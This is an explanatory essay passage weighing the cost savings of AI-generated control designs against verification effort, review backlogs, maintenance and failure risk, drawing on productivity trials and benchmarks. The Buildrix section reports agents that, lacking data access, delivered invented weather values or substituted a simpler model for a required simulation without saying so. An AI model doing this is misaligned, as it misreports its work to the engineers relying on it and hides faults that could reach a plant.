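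The 20% is an illustration, but for real chips, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) estimates that verification accounts for 60–70% of development cost and time. If AI did everything else instantly and at no cost, development would be only about 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. A tool that also shortened verification could save much more.

For the reactor, "extensive testing" follows the drawing. If we assume, for illustration, that testing takes four hours per section, Spec2Control would save 22% to 30% of the total time spent on drawing, review and testing.

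Software companies have already run into this limit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied about 700 firms between 2021 and early 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the agents, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but the delay occurred at review, as the formula predicts.

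### Eight building projects

In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared engineers and agents more directly. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, eight building engineering projects that engineers had already completed, such as modelling a heat pump and predicting a building's occupancy the next day. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort.

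| | Agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 100 | 78 | 84 |
| Attempts that met every requirement | 79% | 100% |
| Time | 9 minutes per run on average | 8 to 160 reported hours per project |
| Model fees | $0.58 per run on average | None |

The engineers scored 100% because of how Jiang and colleagues selected the projects. An AI grader wrote a scoring script for each project, and the team accepted the project only if the engineer's own result passed, so only an agent could fail.

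The six-point gap in the mean scores is also hard to interpret. On two projects, the pass mark was close to the engineer's own result, so the engineers scored only 27 and 56, and the agents matched or beat them. On the other six, the engineers must have averaged about 98. On one of those six, the heat pump, 11 agent runs found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer's method had missed.

The agents worked from much better requests than engineers usually write. An AI reviewer questioned each project's engineer until the request specified the data, the output files, the scoring rules and four other points. This took the engineers a median of 65 minutes. On the seven projects that also had an original request, the agents' average score rose from 27 with the original request to 75 with the improved one, and their success rate rose from 5% to 76%.

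Many of the failures with the original requests were about format. For example, nine runs collected the correct weather data but omitted coordinate columns that nobody had asked for. The original requests put the agents at a disadvantage because the engineers already knew what their projects needed. The improved requests may have given the agents an advantage, because they could aim at scoring rules that probably didn't exist when the engineers did their work.

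Writing the improved request takes 65 minutes, which at $100 an hour costs $108, nearly 190 times the fee for a run. Even with another nine minutes added, the total is far less than eight hours, so the agents save a lot of time.

The comparison leaves out the time an engineer would need to check the result. When agents couldn't reach the internet or a simulator, some delivered invented values in the correct format. Nine runs did this with weather data, and eight runs on another project replaced the required simulation with a simpler model. The scoring scripts had correct data to compare with, but an engineer starting a new project would have to find such problems by inspecting the files. This check would take longest for a safety function, and none of the eight projects was one.

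### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance determines who uses AI or which tasks allow it, so differences in skill should even out. Most such trials have involved software developers. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes one in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an assistant. It also describes field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which the number of completed tasks rose by 26%.

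By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 developers took 19% longer to complete their work when they could use AI. They worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they knew well, and afterwards they believed that AI had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust savings that nobody has timed, including Spec2Control's.

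METR, the research group behind that trial, repeated it in late 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results are compatible with no effect. The results probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of developers left some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI.

Newer models save more time than older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had AI assistance while trying to make the same training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This pilot compared models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time they save over working without AI.

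None of these trials involved control engineers. Kersting and Benndorf plan to evaluate their PLC assistant and point out that research on such assistants still doesn't measure mental workload or why engineers have to correct them.

### Changes over the life of the plant

A generated design could save money at first but cost more to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this for software with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and the AI users took a median of 30.7% less time. New participants were then randomly assigned the resulting programs and extended them without AI. Neither the time they took nor the quality of their code differed significantly depending on whether the original program was written with AI.

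This result is reassuring, but the trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. It also can't show what happens 15 years later, when an engineer has to change the reactor's interlock and everyone who worked on the original has left.

Each change also invalidates some earlier checks, and Wang argues that its cost depends heavily on how many. Suppose an engineer lowers the reactor's high limit from 90% to 86.6%. If the engineer edits only that number, the tests near the limit need repeating, but the comparison of all 32 connections remains valid. If the engineer changes the narrative and regenerates the diagram, any connection might differ, so every check needs repeating.

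Wang illustrates this with invented figures. A change takes 100 units of time, made up of 20 for generation, 10 for coordination and 70 for checking. A generator that is 20 times faster reduces the total to 81. If three-quarters of the earlier checks also remain valid, and keeping track of them costs 4 units, the total is

$$\frac{20}{20}+10+4+0.25\times70=32.5.$$

Editing a diagram by hand can therefore be cheaper than regenerating it for 63 cents. The saving depends on knowing exactly what each check covers, because a fault can go undetected if an engineer wrongly assumes that an old test still applies.

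### How much added risk cancels the saving

Spec2Control's saving of $134 to $206 per section is small compared with what a failure can cost. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which a generated section is more likely than a human-led one to cause a serious failure over the life of the plant. The saving is gone when $\Delta p\times L$ equals it. If a failure costs $10 million, that happens at

$$\Delta p=\frac{134}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx1.3\times10^{-5}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{206}{10{,}000{,}000}\approx2.1\times10^{-5},$$

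or about 1.3 to 2.1 in 100,000. Including the set-up cost would lower these limits further. The result also depends directly on $L$:

| Cost of a failure | Added probability that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.3 to 2.1 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | 1.3 to 2.1 in 10,000 |
| $10 million | 1.3 to 2.1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 1.3 to 2.1 in 10 million |

A tool can therefore be good value for a section whose worst failure spoils a batch of fertiliser, but a poor choice for one whose failure could release ammonia. $L$ has to include injuries, as it does for the reactor's level protection.

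Unchecked programs are far from meeting these limits. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.5's programs failed about three-quarters of the hard cases. A finished plant would fail less often because checks and reviews would catch most of the faults, but the result shows how much those checks have to achieve. Models also tend to omit security protections, which adds to $\Delta p$.

Nobody can measure such a small difference directly. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that one program's failure probability is below these limits would take roughly 150,000 to 220,000 representative trials without a failure. Showing that a generated program is no worse than an engineer's would take more trials.

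A safeguard that doesn't depend on the program leaves much more room for error in the generated interlock. Suppose the reactor also has the two separate level switches that fail once in 1,000 demands, and the level reaches the limit once in the plant's life. A wrong interlock then leads to an overflow only if the switches also fail. The generated interlock could be 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to be wrong before the saving disappeared, which is a thousand times the increase allowed without the switches.

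This holds only if no common-mode error, such as a wrong level in a shared specification, defeats both protections.

### Spending the saving on checks

A company doesn't have to keep the saving. It could spend part of it on a second reviewer, who would cost about $71 for a section of median length. Suppose that after the first review, one section in 10,000 still contains a fault that will cause a $10 million failure. If the second reviewer catches 39% of such faults, the share of hidden defects that people fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the expected benefit is

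$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times0.39\times\$10{,}000{,}000=\$390.$$

The company would still save $63 to $135 per section and have a safer plant. The actual benefit could be smaller because two reviewers may overlook the same fault.

Generation is also cheap enough to produce several versions of a design. A control engineer would rarely draw the reactor diagram three times, but three generated versions cost $1.89. If one version blocks acid in an empty reactor and another adds an exception for start-up, the narrative is ambiguous, and the process engineer can decide which is right before anyone builds the controller. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the same model wrote them all.

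*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project in which agents spent effort on better tests. The agents adapted an encryption circuit to a new card that holds secret keys, which involved writing or changing 12,875 lines of RTL code. According to logs the agents wrote, the human operator spent at least 19 hours on this over 15 weeks, and more than half of the recorded time went into getting the hardware to work on the card.

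The circuit passed its tests, so Park and colleagues examined how good the tests were. Software made 399 versions of three modules, each with one random change, and reran the tests. The tests detected 76% of the changes. Some of the rest had no effect on the circuit's behaviour, but others went undetected because of gaps in the tests. For instance, none of the tests run on the module that recovers a shared key checked how it responds to a corrupted message.

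One agent then wrote five new tests in an hour and 43 minutes. On a fresh set of random changes, the detection rate rose from 48% to 74% for that module and from 76% to 82% for the second, and stayed at 88% for the third. The circuit passed all the new tests, so they found no faults, but they would make it more likely that a fault introduced by a later change is noticed.

More AI review was less useful for some flaws. The researchers planted four flaws in the part that protects the keys and told AI reviewers which part to examine. The reviewers found a flaw in only three of 20 sessions. Formal checks flagged all four, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had kept only flaws those checks could detect. The study covered one operator and one family of designs, so it can't establish how much such work would save, and Park and colleagues claim no speed-up. Their results do suggest that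 a company should spend money on different kinds of checks rather than on repeating one kind.

Extra versions can also overwhelm the people who review them. Wang gives a simple condition for avoiding a growing backlog:

$$\frac{\lambda\,q\,E}{m}<1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of candidates per day, $q$ the share that goes forward to review, $E$ the time per review and $m$ the review time available per day. If a tool produces 20 candidate diagrams a day and one engineer has six hours to review them, the left side is $20\times42.8/360\approx2.4$, and the backlog grows. If automatic checks discard 60% of the candidates first, it falls to 0.95, and the engineer can just keep up. Cutting each review to 15 minutes would clear the backlog too, but the engineer would then probably miss more of the faults that the extra candidates were meant to expose.
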